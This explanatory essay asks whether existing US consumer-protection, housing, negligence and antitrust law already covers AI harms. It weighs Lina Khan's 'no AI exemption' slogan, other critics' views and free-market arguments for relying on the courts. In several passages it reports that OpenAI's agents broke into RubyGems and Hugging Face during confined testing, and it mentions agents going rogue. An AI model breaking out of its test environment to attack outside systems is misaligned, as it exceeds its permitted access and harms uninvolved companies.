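# Does existing law already cover AI harms? The "no AI exemption" argument

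## The laws at issue and how they reach a new technology

"No AI exemption" is the position that a law applies to conduct involving artificial intelligence (AI) exactly as it applies to the same conduct without AI. For example, a false claim about a product breaks the same rules whether a copywriter or a chatbot wrote it. Some AI ethics researchers and consumer-protection lawyers infer that regulators and injured people can hold AI companies to account without waiting for new legislation. Some free-market writers conclude from the same premise that legislatures have little left to do. Others want statutes written for AI because they think the older laws leave too much uncovered.

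US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice the previous year's number, and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer from the Institute for Law & AI.

Much of the argument depends on distinguishing two similar statements. "The law applies to AI" means that using AI does not exempt anyone from the law. "The law is enough for AI" means that the law, in practice, prevents or repairs the harms AI does. The first can be true while the second is false because of ordinary features of legal claims, most of which are much older than computers.

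### Laws that name no tool

General law is law written without reference to any technology. It includes the law of fraud, discrimination, consumer protection, negligence and product liability. Most of it forbids a kind of conduct or a result. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the broadest federal consumer-protection law, is typical. It outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" and empowers the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to prevent them (govinfo, *Unfair methods of competition unlawful; prevention by Commission*). Congress added this prohibition in 1938. Many state statutes are just as broad. *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* (Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera, 2025) cites those of Arizona, North Carolina and Minnesota, whose wording plausibly covers a lender's algorithm without mentioning one.

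The Fair Housing Act of 1968 works the same way. Its central clause, in govinfo's *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices*, makes it unlawful to refuse to rent a home to someone "because of race, color, religion, sex, familial status, or national origin". The clause does not depend on how the landlord reached the decision. Although the Congress of 1968 had human landlords and agents in mind, a court can determine whether someone refused a tenant, and why, without guessing what that Congress would have thought of software.

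Legislatures draft laws this way because nobody can list in advance every tool a person might use to cheat or exclude someone, and a list would show cheats which tools the law didn't cover.

Federal agencies have read the older statutes this way. Brennen and colleagues cite a 2023 court filing in which the Department of Justice treated the Fair Housing Act as covering algorithmic tenant screening. They also cite guidance from the same year in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders they must give specific reasons for refusing credit, with "no special exemption for artificial intelligence". Professional duties also apply when people use AI. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that a lawyer must check the citations in a court filing whether they came from a legal database or a language model.

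An AI-specific statute is a law whose duties apply because a system counts as AI or as an automated decision system. Colorado has the best-known American example. The state passed a broad AI Act in 2024 but repealed and replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It covers "automated decision-making technology", which processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The duties apply when that output materially influences a decision about, for example, a job, a loan, insurance or a home lease.

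A legislature that regulates a tool has to define it. Colorado's definition excludes calculators, spell-checkers, spam filters and databases, as well as spreadsheets that use no machine learning and leave the analysis to a human. General law needs no such list, and a company cannot escape it by arguing that its product is a spreadsheet. But general law contains few duties designed for the tool. Under Colorado's 2024 Act, Kraus (2026) notes in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, a business using AI for important decisions would have had to run annual impact assessments and a risk management program, while people making the same decisions without AI had only to obey anti-discrimination law.

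Some statutes about AI also contain the no-exemption rule. Under Colorado's new law, using the technology does not "excuse, justify, or provide a defense to" any obligation under other state or federal law. A 2025 California law bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The line between general laws and laws written for AI has become a political question. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress override (preempt) state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but leave states free to enforce "laws of general applicability" against AI developers and users. Kraus finds that phrase ambiguous. In some contexts it is a term of art for laws that apply to a field without deliberately targeting it. On that reading, a state ban on child sexual abuse material would survive, but a child-safety law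 written for chatbots might not.

### Elements, and who must prove them

Lawyers break a legal claim into elements, the facts that together make up the wrong. The person bringing the claim usually has to prove every element, and the claim fails if any is missing, so a victim can lose even when the law applies.

The Fair Housing Act bars landlords from refusing to rent a home, or otherwise making it unavailable, because of a trait listed in the Act. It exempts owner-occupied buildings with no more than four units, though Brennen and colleagues note that California's own housing law removes that exemption. An applicant turned away because of a clerical error also loses the home, but the error alone gives that person no claim under this clause. Protected traits also vary from place to place. Illinois adds age and marital status, among others, so a refusal that is lawful in one state can be unlawful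 in another.

Some claims also require a particular mental state: the defendant must have acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness. In housing law, for example, a separate federal provision, *42 U.S.C. § 3631* (Counsel Stack), makes it a crime to interfere with someone's renting of a home because of race or another listed trait, but only if the offender acts willfully and "by force or threat of force". A landlord who rejects an application because of the applicant's race, without using force or threats, breaks the civil rule but not the criminal one. A low score from a computer program would not, by itself, meet the criminal provision either.

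Most of the law in the debate over AI harms is civil rather than criminal. In a civil case, the claimant generally has to show that their claims are more likely true than not, and a losing defendant has to pay money or obey a court order. In a criminal case, the prosecutor has to prove guilt, often including intent, beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can mean prison.

### Who can bring a case

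The statute determines whether a government body, a private person, or both can bring a civil case. An injured person can sue only if the statute provides a private right of action, which is the right to go to court without waiting for an agency. Section 5 of the FTC Act provides none, so a consumer deceived by a company cannot sue under it. Only the FTC can enforce it, and the FTC's power does not extend to banks. The Fair Housing Act provides a private right of action and also lets federal authorities bring cases. Many state consumer-protection statutes also allow both private and government suits.

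An agency can demand documents before it files a case, and it can seek an order that changes how a company treats everyone. But it chooses its cases, and victims cannot compel it to take theirs. A private plaintiff who can find a lawyer can seek compensation for a loss that no agency has time to pursue. Colorado's new statute lets only the state attorney general enforce its notice and record-keeping duties. It creates no new private right of action, but it preserves any rights people already have under discrimination, consumer-protection and product liability law.

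### Rules before harm and rules after it

Some rules, such as a licence, a mandatory safety test or a required warning, apply to a company before its product injures anyone, and even if it never does. Damages and penalties come after an injury. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that liability for negligence or defective products works at both stages, since the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to prevent injuries, and the damages compensate people who are injured.

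They choose between rules that apply in advance and rules that act afterwards mostly by the type of harm. Rules in advance are more useful where nobody can undo the damage, or where it happens too fast for a court to help, as with a fake video of a candidate days before an election. But someone has to predict the harm, which is hard with a technology that has so many uses, and a bad prediction produces a rule that is too broad. The two kinds of rule also differ in who bears the cost. Companies pay first to comply with rules in advance, and typically pass the expense on to customers. Under rules that act afterwards, the victim bears the loss first and then has to seek compensation through a slow and uncertain process. That process works poorly for people without lawyers and for large groups whose members have each lost a little.

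General law, like AI statutes, can impose rules before harm occurs. The App Association's *Application of Existing U.S. Laws to Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a trade group's outline of the laws that already reach AI, includes the Food and Drug Administration's review of AI diagnostic tools before they go on sale, under medical-device law that predates those tools. Consumer-protection law mostly applies after harm. Brennen and colleagues call the state statutes "typically reactive" because they require no audits, disclosure of datasets or impact assessments, so there may be nothing to enforce until a consumer has already suffered a recognizable harm.

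### Developer, deployer and user

An AI product usually involves several parties. The developer is the company that builds the system. The deployer is the company or person that puts it to use on others. The user, in the everyday sense, is whoever operates it, such as a student asking a chatbot for help. One company can fill more than one role. For example, OpenAI builds its GPT models and also runs ChatGPT, the service based on them. A person affected by a decision may fill none of these roles. A job applicant whom a program has ranked did not build or choose the program, and often did not know it existed.

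Sources use the term "deployer" differently. Under Colorado's statute, an employer that buys a hiring tool and uses it on candidates is the deployer, and the firm that sells the tool is a developer. Curl and Rozenshtein would call the seller an "application deployer" and the employer an institutional end user. Colorado's terms are more convenient here because they distinguish the company that made the tool from the company that made the decision.

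### A refused tenant

An invented case illustrates how these laws apply. Reed applies for an apartment in a forty-unit building. The landlord (the deployer) sends her details to a screening tool whose vendor (the developer) advertises its scores as free of bias. The tool returns a score of 540. The landlord's policy is to refuse anyone below 600, and Reed gets a two-line email turning her down. She belongs to a racial minority and suspects that her race affected the score.

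At least three claims could arise, and each needs different facts.

| Claim | Against whom | Who might bring it | Facts it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | The vendor | The FTC or a state attorney general; perhaps the landlord, as the customer | What the vendor promised, whether the promise was misleading, what evidence the vendor had for it, and whether it mattered to buyers |
| Discrimination | The landlord, and possibly the vendor | Reed, or a government body | That the law covers the building, that the landlord refused her, and that race was the reason or that the tool disadvantages a racial group without adequate justification (disparate impact) |
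| Negligence | The vendor or the landlord | Reed | That the defendant owed her a duty of care, acted carelessly, and thereby caused a loss that the courts will compensate |

The deception claim closely resembles a real case. In December 2024 the FTC brought a complaint against IntelliVision, a company that sold facial recognition software, alleging that it had no evidence for its claim of "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC then finalized a settlement by a vote of 5–0. The order bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias unless it has competent and reliable testing to support them. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether the allegations were true. The case also concerned the company's marketing claims rather than the software's effects on any particular person, so a similar order against Reed's vendor might correct its advertising without getting her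 an apartment.

Reed can learn very little about her discrimination claim from her own score. She would want to know what data went into it, how other applicants scored, and whether the landlord ever waived the 600 cutoff. The vendor and the landlord hold nearly all of that information. A negligence claim requires different facts. Even if the vendor never tested its product, Reed would have to show that a carefully built tool would have scored her above 600, and persuade a court that a software company owes a duty of care to a stranger who lost a tenancy but suffered no physical injury.

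Either claim can also be valid without the other. A vendor with no test results may have deceived its customers even if its tool happens to treat every group alike, and a vendor that tested thoroughly and reported the results honestly may still have sold a tool that discriminates.

If the building were in Colorado and the refusal came after January 1, 2027, the new statute would add some duties. The landlord would have to give notice that it uses such a tool, though a prominent public posting would be enough. Within thirty days of refusing Reed, it would have to describe in plain language the part the tool played. She could ask for the tool's name and the types and sources of personal data behind the score, correct factual errors, and request a review by a trained person with power to reverse the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The landlord could withhold trade secrets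 if it told her so. Some of this information might help her with the discrimination claim, which she would still have to prove under the older law. Only the attorney general could enforce the new duties, and in most cases only after giving the landlord sixty days to correct a violation.

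## The critics' argument and who makes it

Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, gave the position its slogan on April 25, 2023. "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," Khan said at a joint announcement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Justice Department's civil rights division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (O'Brien 2023). The European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time, and some Americans wanted a similar law. The regulators replied that many of the most harmful AI products might already violate civil rights and anti-fraud laws.

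In their joint statement, the four agencies told companies how they interpreted the statutes they already enforced. The statement created no new duties, and courts remained free to interpret those statutes differently. It dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems, which the agencies attributed to skewed data, systems too opaque to check, and developers who had not considered how customers would use their products.

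Khan extended the slogan to antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding and dominant companies from unlawfully shutting out rivals. In a November 2023 speech at Stanford, reported in SIEPR's *FTC's Lina Khan warns Big Tech over AI*, she promised not to let companies use "claims of innovation" as "cover for lawbreaking". In April 2024, five cabinet departments (Education, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, and Labor) joined a second version of the joint statement, which covered fair competition and consumer protection as well as civil rights.

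In those years officials aimed the message at any business that used automated systems. By autumn 2026 Khan had left the FTC, and most of the people repeating the message were outside government. They were arguing with a much smaller group of companies, the ones building the most powerful models.

### The argument returns in September 2026

Some of this criticism predates the autumn. Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, discussed her op-ed "It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable" on a June call about state attorneys general, recorded in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Liability* (2026). But the argument reached a wide audience in September, amid public alarm about AI.

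In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-leaning magazine *The American Prospect*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) ask beneath their headline, "Why panic when you could just use existing laws?" They describe what led to the "mass panic". Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems two months before they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down and that the government should let the biggest firms coordinate the slowdown.

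Khan had made the same point on X on Sunday, September 13. She wrote that law enforcers could already charge companies and their chief executives over "dangerous, unvetted, or defective products", and that debate about new legal regimes should not distract anyone from that (Wright, 2026, *A Reminder From Lina Khan*, Gizmodo). She also cited a 1934 Supreme Court decision on unfair competition to suggest that a company might break the law by taking risks that push its rivals to do the same. By October 1 she had turned the post into an op-ed, "There Are Plenty of Laws on the Books to Check the A.I. Giants", which she discussed in an NPR interview (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*).

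Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, gave the fullest legal version of the critics' argument in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). Teachout says AI companies have been seeking immunity from the antitrust law against collusion, a new federal agency to license large models, and a moratorium on states enforcing their own laws. She sees behind these requests "a demand not to be subject to law itself as it normally operates".

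Teachout would rely on financial incentives instead. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm, and its investors have a reason to insist that it does. Securities law adds pressure because a company that sells shares to the public must disclose the material risks of its business. A chief executive who believes the product could destroy civilization would have to disclose that. Teachout predicts that investors would then keep their money and that the company, anticipating this, would not build the product.

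The prediction is doubtful, because the heads of the leading labs warned publicly of catastrophe for years and investors still gave them billions of dollars. Teachout's evidence from older industries is stronger. She credits liability with making cars safer, and lawsuits over missing warnings with forcing drugmakers to disclose risks that regulators had overlooked. In both cases, though, the legal pressure came after people had been hurt.

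Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, is more concerned with how the companies talk. Ringer (2026), in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, accuses them of trying to "launder responsibility to the tools they build". Ringer writes that when a lab describes its systems as so intelligent that they might turn on humanity of their own volition, people lose sight of the company that decided to build them. One of Ringer's examples is the Hugging Face break-in, in which tools built by OpenAI got into Hugging Face's systems during routine testing in a confined environment.

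Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, makes both complaints, about language and about law, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (October 1, 2026). Gebru says that tech leaders market "faulty, unreliable systems" as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody will hold them "liable through existing laws".

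Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, often appear alongside Gebru in accounts of this debate, and they share her scorn for stories about extinction. Their May podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), presents a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held on AI's "existential threat" as a stop on his "descent into doomerism". But this dispute is about which risks are real, and someone could agree with Bender and Hanna entirely and still think existing law is hopeless.

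### The argument step by step

None of these writers sets out the whole argument as a proof. Put together from their various statements, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The law governs what people and companies do, whatever tools they use to do it.
2. An AI system is a tool that a company chooses to build, sell or use, so the company answers for what happens.
3. Treating AI as unprecedented makes the existing law look unsuitable and puts off the day when anyone has to answer.
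4. The companies would have great influence over a legal regime written only for AI, so it would probably end up serving them (regulatory capture).
5. Officials and injured people should therefore enforce the existing law now.

The claim that law governs conduct is the safest part of the argument. The housing and consumer statutes support it, and few lawyers on any side dispute it as a general rule. But it establishes less than the slogan implies, because authority to bring a charge doesn't guarantee winning. Khan was more careful when George Stephanopoulos asked her on October 4 whether individual AI leaders could be responsible for a model that went rogue without their intending it. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she replies that private cases are already raising the question. When agents repeatedly behave dangerously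 and companies keep developing them the same way without full guardrails, she says, that "starts to raise very serious questions". Three weeks earlier she had written of authority to charge chief executives. Both statements can be true, but only the later one suggests how hard such a case might be.

The word "tool" fits some AI harms better than others. A landlord who rejects everyone with a score below 600 has made a decision with a tool, as a landlord with a paper checklist would. The comparison is weaker when an AI agent breaks into a company that nobody told it to attack. But the critics do not need to prove that OpenAI wanted the break-in, because negligence depends on whether a careful company would have foreseen the danger and guarded against it. Khan told ABC News that, according to recent reporting, the companies were "very much on notice that their systems could act like this".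 Public warnings from a lab's own executives that the technology may slip out of control could also help to show that the danger was foreseeable.

Critics who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore make the same argument and want the same lawsuits. Gebru thinks the claims of existential risk are overblown. Teachout takes the companies' warnings as a reason to apply ordinary law more strictly. She reasons that if a product might kill large numbers of people, a government should be especially unwilling to release its maker from liability.

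Critics base the claim about delay mainly on the history of the internet. Khan recalls that a decade ago social media companies also suggested that existing rules did not fit their technology and offered to police themselves. Teachout points to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that protects websites from much of the liability for what users post. She says that for thirty years it blocked ordinary negligence and product liability claims, and that a generation of investors came to think a new technology gets its own rules.

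Her description is a little too sweeping, since some courts have allowed claims over an app's design to proceed despite Section 230. More importantly, the two stories describe different mechanisms. Section 230 is an exemption that Congress enacted, so it supports Teachout's warning against trading old laws for new ones. Khan's story is about enforcers standing idle while legislators talked, and the effect of the word "unprecedented" is harder to establish there. An attorney general can still sue under a consumer-protection statute while Congress holds hearings on AI. If talk of new law causes delay, it does so by taking up officials' attention and giving them an excuse.

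Not everyone who calls AI unprecedented wants to avoid accountability. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Selbst, 2025) describes a camp that sees generative AI as a fundamentally new class of technology, with a scale and autonomy that existing regulators are poorly equipped to handle, and concludes that society needs new laws and institutions. They may be wrong, but they are asking for more restraint on companies. Ramzanali and Lenhart are as hostile to unregulated Big Tech as Khan is, but their *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) argues that relying on laws written for other industries is a shortcut whose problems build up over time. They want a new expert agency.

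### Applying the law, enforcing it first, and relying on it alone

The slogan "no AI exemption" can support three conclusions, and the people who use it do not all hold the same ones:

- **The law applies.** Using AI excuses nobody.
- **Enforce it first.** Officials should use the powers they have before, or at least while, legislators write new ones.
- **The law is enough.** Legislators have nothing important to add.

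All the critics accept that existing law applies to AI. The four agencies claimed little more than that in 2023, because they were announcing how they would use their own powers and did not need to take a position on what Congress should do.

In her September post, Khan called for enforcing existing law first. Readers of the coverage could easily think she also opposed new legislation. Wright sums up her view by asking why anyone should labor over something new "when an existing solution will work just fine", but Khan herself said that the debate should not distract from the laws already in force. She made her support for new legislation clear on October 4, when she told ABC News, "Congress needs to legislate."

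Khan said that day that the country had a long history of governing technologies that were both transformative and dangerous, and she named railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. Congress passed statutes for each industry and gave an agency special powers over it. A drugmaker needs approval before it sells a new medicine, and a utility needs a license to run a reactor. According to the argument's fourth step, bespoke regimes like these invite capture. Railroads are an especially awkward precedent, since economists and historians have long used the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate them, as a stock example of a captured agency. Khan may think that the benefits are worth the risk, or that better design can reduce it, but she cannot hold that every regime written for one technology is a trap.

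Teachout, one of the strongest defenders of existing law, avoids the difficulty by objecting only to its replacement. In her Capitol Forum essay, she wants to "radically strengthen" the existing legal regimes and "pass additional safety laws on top". She thinks existing law is not enough as it stands, and concedes that the legal system is partly unprepared. She blames this on the weakening of consumer-protection law, criminal law and tort law (which lets injured people claim damages, for example for negligence). She proposes much stronger private rights of action and better laws for whistleblower lawsuits, among other repairs. Most of these changes would require legislation.

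Gebru's position is harder to determine from the Democracy Now! interview alone, where she complains that companies are escaping liability under existing laws but doesn't say whether that liability would suffice. She had been clearer in March 2023, when she, Bender and two co-authors of their paper on "stochastic parrots" answered an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wanted regulation to enforce transparency, including by requiring companies to document and disclose their training data. This would be a new duty, since general law does not impose it.

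The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research institutes that share these writers' outlook, also want new rules. AI Now, which Sarah Myers West has co-directed, lists a "zero-trust" policy agenda for AI among its priorities. The phrase comes from a framework it published in 2023 with two advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The framework's first principle is to enforce existing laws vigorously. The next is to set simple, bright-line rules, and the last is to make companies prove that their systems are not harmful, whereas the burden of proof usually falls on the person complaining.

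Hardly any of the critics think existing law is enough. The *Prospect* article may come closest, since "just use existing laws" sounds like a complete policy, but Wimbish and Dayen were objecting to panic in Congress, which is compatible with wanting calmer legislation later. Those who do think existing law is sufficient are mostly free-market writers, who trust it for different reasons.

### What the labs asked for

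The capture argument is testable. If AI companies want special rules because those rules would serve them, their requests should reflect that.

AI companies did ask for a literal exemption from antitrust law. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported for Reuters that Anthropic's chief executive had called in an essay for antitrust permission so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace of development. Companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to add one to the annual defense bill.

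The companies had a legal reason to ask for an exemption. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to limit output. If the three leading labs promised each other to release stronger models more slowly, a prosecutor or a customer could describe the promise as that kind of agreement. By asking for an exemption, the companies therefore conceded the critics' first point, that existing law already applies to them.

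Whether the request is also an attempt at capture depends on the motive, and the evidence about motive is weaker. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, thinks the motive is commercial. In a post that Wright quotes, he says that the leading labs face a threat from open models, which anyone can download and run, and that their talk of human extinction is a cover for "a cartel of billionaire AI companies". Wimbish and Dayen suspect that the labs' finances explain their sudden interest in slowing down, since OpenAI and Anthropic were spending heavily. Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that the companies were using the safety story as an excuse not to sell shares to the public. She also hears in their warnings a coded message that the technology will bring utopia if they control it and apocalypse if anyone else has it.

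However, a sincere lab would also ask for antitrust permission. Suppose a company believes that its next model is dangerous and that a rival will build one anyway. Slowing down alone would achieve little, and agreeing with the rival to slow down together may be illegal. A company that wanted a cartel would make the same request, so an observer cannot infer a company's motive from the request alone.

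A slowdown among the leading AI companies would give makers of open models time to catch up, so it makes sense as a purely commercial scheme only if something else, such as new regulation, holds their competitors back. On September 15, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

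A lab could make its case for an exemption more credible by asking for a narrower one. A cartel would gain little from permission to share test results about dangerous behavior but a great deal from permission to agree on release dates. Teachout says that companies need no exemption to exchange safety information. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, includes a debate over whether coordinating the rollout of new capabilities needs special protection. One position in that debate is that existing antitrust principles can already identify genuine safety cooperation. This is close to Teachout's view, although the Chamber and Teachout agree on little else.

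In listing their demands, Teachout treats "AI companies" as a single bloc, but they don't all want the same things. In 2025, for instance, Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A licensing agency, a ban on state enforcement and an antitrust exemption would look like one plan if one company had asked for all three, but coming from different companies they look more like ordinary lobbying, albeit by parties with a great deal to gain.

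The evidence that AI labs have sought liability relief is even thinner. Bracken (2026), in *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, reports that the Treasury Secretary told the House Financial Services Committee on September 15 that the best way to guarantee safety was for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, quotes him more bluntly as saying, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility." These remarks are clearer evidence of the government's position than of any request for an exemption. Wright (2026), in *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*, describes Bessent as urging caution about any calls for a liability exemption, which does not show that a particular lab had made one. The critics can cite an open request on antitrust, but they are relying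 on suspicion when it comes to liability.

### Capture and the choice of enforcer

Gebru was premature in saying that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", if capture means regulation that ends up serving the companies it was meant to restrain. In September administration officials were turning the companies down, and the administration saw the antitrust bid as an attempt to keep competitors out, or "moat-digging" in the words of the Law360 headline.

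But the companies did get a set of voluntary safety standards, which President Trump and leading tech executives signed at the White House on September 29, according to Goodman (2026) in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. Trump said that the industry would be "self-policing" and, when a reporter asked whether the agreement was binding, that it was "morally" so. Earlier that month, the antitrust writer Matt Stoller had warned about this kind of outcome in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026). He considers letting the builders of AI decide how they are governed a more immediate danger than the machines. The administration may also have softened on liability. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that Trump's new AI task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical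 incidents, though a news item on a software vendor's website is fairly weak evidence. US aviation regulators make a similar bargain, waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own mistakes. If the AI proposal covers only penalties from agencies, injured people can still sue.

The voluntary accord is a problem for the argument's fourth step, because the companies obtained it without any AI statute. The general law was in force throughout, but the outcome depended on whether the officials in charge of it would act, and Khan doubts that they will. In the same week as the accord, the FTC confirmed a broad investigation into possible deception and consumer harm by several AI companies, which appeared to be the enforcement that the critics had been demanding. Khan told ABC News to take it "with a huge grain of salt", because Ferguson had said plainly that the president decides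 what the agency does.

Her doubt is reasonable, but it applies to old statutes as much as to new ones. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so consumers have no other way to enforce it if the White House or the industry controls the agency. Teachout wants state attorneys general and private plaintiffs to be able to sue as well, "so that capture at the federal level does not mean wholesale capture". This is probably the best form of the capture argument. A new AI statute that let injured people sue would be harder to capture than Section 5, but Colorado's new notice duties share Section 5's weakness because only the state attorney general can enforce them.

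## Two other conclusions: no new law, or new AI statutes

Free-market writers begin with the same sentence as Khan. "There is no AI exemption," writes Chisholm in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, which the Foundation for Economic Education, a libertarian think tank, published in October 2026. Chisholm lists much the same laws as the critics, from negligence to fair lending, and advises legislators to rely on them until experience "reveals a harm that existing law cannot reach". This presumption against new law still allows preventive rules, but Chisholm says legislators who want them should name the danger, show why current law falls short, and fit the remedy to it.

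NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, published a blunter one-page version in 2023. It matches each kind of AI harm with an existing law or agency. For example, it assigns deceptive marketing to the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and stolen intellectual property to copyright suits. Some of the matches are poor. For bias in policing and sentencing, NetChoice lists the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for federal judges and has no authority over the software a city police department buys. For deepfake images, it lists state laws on revenge porn. Most states passed those laws only in the 2010s to fill a gap, after victims had found that older privacy and harassment law often did not help them.

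### The case for leaving it to the courts

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) gives the position its fullest defense. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that the common law, the rules judges build up by deciding cases, can handle AI with little help from legislatures. In Dickinson's view, legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general".

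Defamation is a good test of whether existing law covers AI harms, because no human writes the false statement. ChatGPT, for example, wrongly stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Dickinson, following the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, argues that defamation law requires a defendant to publish a false and damaging statement with some degree of fault, but has never required a human author, and that carelessly designing a machine can count as fault. In 1983 a Georgia court held a phone company liable for libel after its directory printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear", although nobody had meant to write the insult.

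Courts can also change a rule when it doesn't fit new facts. Suppose nobody can tell whether a coding choice or the training data made a self-driving car swerve. According to Dickinson, judges could leave the injured person to bear the loss, presume that the carmaker was careless until it proves otherwise, or hold it liable without proof of fault. Dickinson does not choose among them. Courts do have this flexibility, but a judge who makes carmakers liable without fault for their software is also making new law. A legislature could make the same change and give companies more warning.

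Dickinson prefers judges to legislatures because of what economists call the knowledge problem. Friedrich Hayek argued that the information a central planner would need is scattered among millions of people, who could not put much of it into words. To write good rules for self-driving cars, a legislature would have to know what the sensors can do, how much risk people in each town will accept, and how they weigh safety against convenience. A court only needs to understand the case in front of it. Chisholm adds that thousands of judges working on real disputes learn more than one body writing rules in advance.

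But judges also have limited knowledge, because they see only the disputes that someone brings and learn little from those that settle. For example, Reed, the tenant with the score of 540, may never find out enough to sue.

The history in the article is entertaining but less persuasive. When elevators were new, courts applied the ordinary duty of care to them, and by 1905 a treatise on elevator law was in its second edition. Legislatures then added many rules. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and New York barred women from operating elevators before 7 a.m. These rules look silly, but Dickinson's own footnotes also mention statutes that required safety clutches and automatic doors. A selection of the oddest rules can't show whether elevator legislation did more good than harm, which depends partly on how many deaths those devices prevented.

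Free-market writers sound a lot like Teachout on regulatory capture. They rely on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them and have it designed for their benefit. A rule may be worth millions to one company while costing each voter a few cents, so the company hires lobbyists and the voter does nothing. Large companies can also absorb compliance costs more easily. Chisholm's example is drones, which must stay within their operators' sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver. Amazon can afford to seek approval, but a startup may not be able to.

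Dickinson's main case study is California's privacy act of 2018. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a ballot initiative, and industry lobbyists softened its terms. Dickinson concludes that the real choice is "between the status quo and whatever Google might wish the law to be". Yet he grants that the act meaningfully expanded users' rights, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The episode supports the claim that lobbying weakens statutes more strongly than the claim that a weakened statute is worse than none.

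### Easterbrook's horse and Lessig's reply

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, made a well-known early version of the argument that a technology does not need its own law. In 1996 he told a conference on the law of cyberspace that the subject made about as much sense as "the law of the horse". Courts had decided many cases about horses, including sales, kicks, races and veterinary care, but he argued that a student who collected them would learn a little about each and miss the principles of contract and tort that connect them.

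Easterbrook first criticized the law school curriculum, then extended the point to legislation. He argued that lawmakers who barely understood a fast-changing technology would probably get its rules wrong. He advised them to make general rules clear, create property rights where none existed, make bargaining easier, and otherwise let cyberspace develop by itself, a modest program that still called for some new law.

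The International Center for Law & Economics, in *ICLE Response to the AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, applies the argument to AI. If cameras were a new invention, people could list many possible harms, from secret filming to planning a burglary. But nobody would want a single accountability framework for cameras, because privacy and burglary laws already deal with the misuse. The center thinks "AI" is an even worse category, since it covers chatbots, image generators and recommendation engines, which share little except the name. It accepts strict rules for the few things whose main use is criminal, such as switchblades, which many jurisdictions ban.

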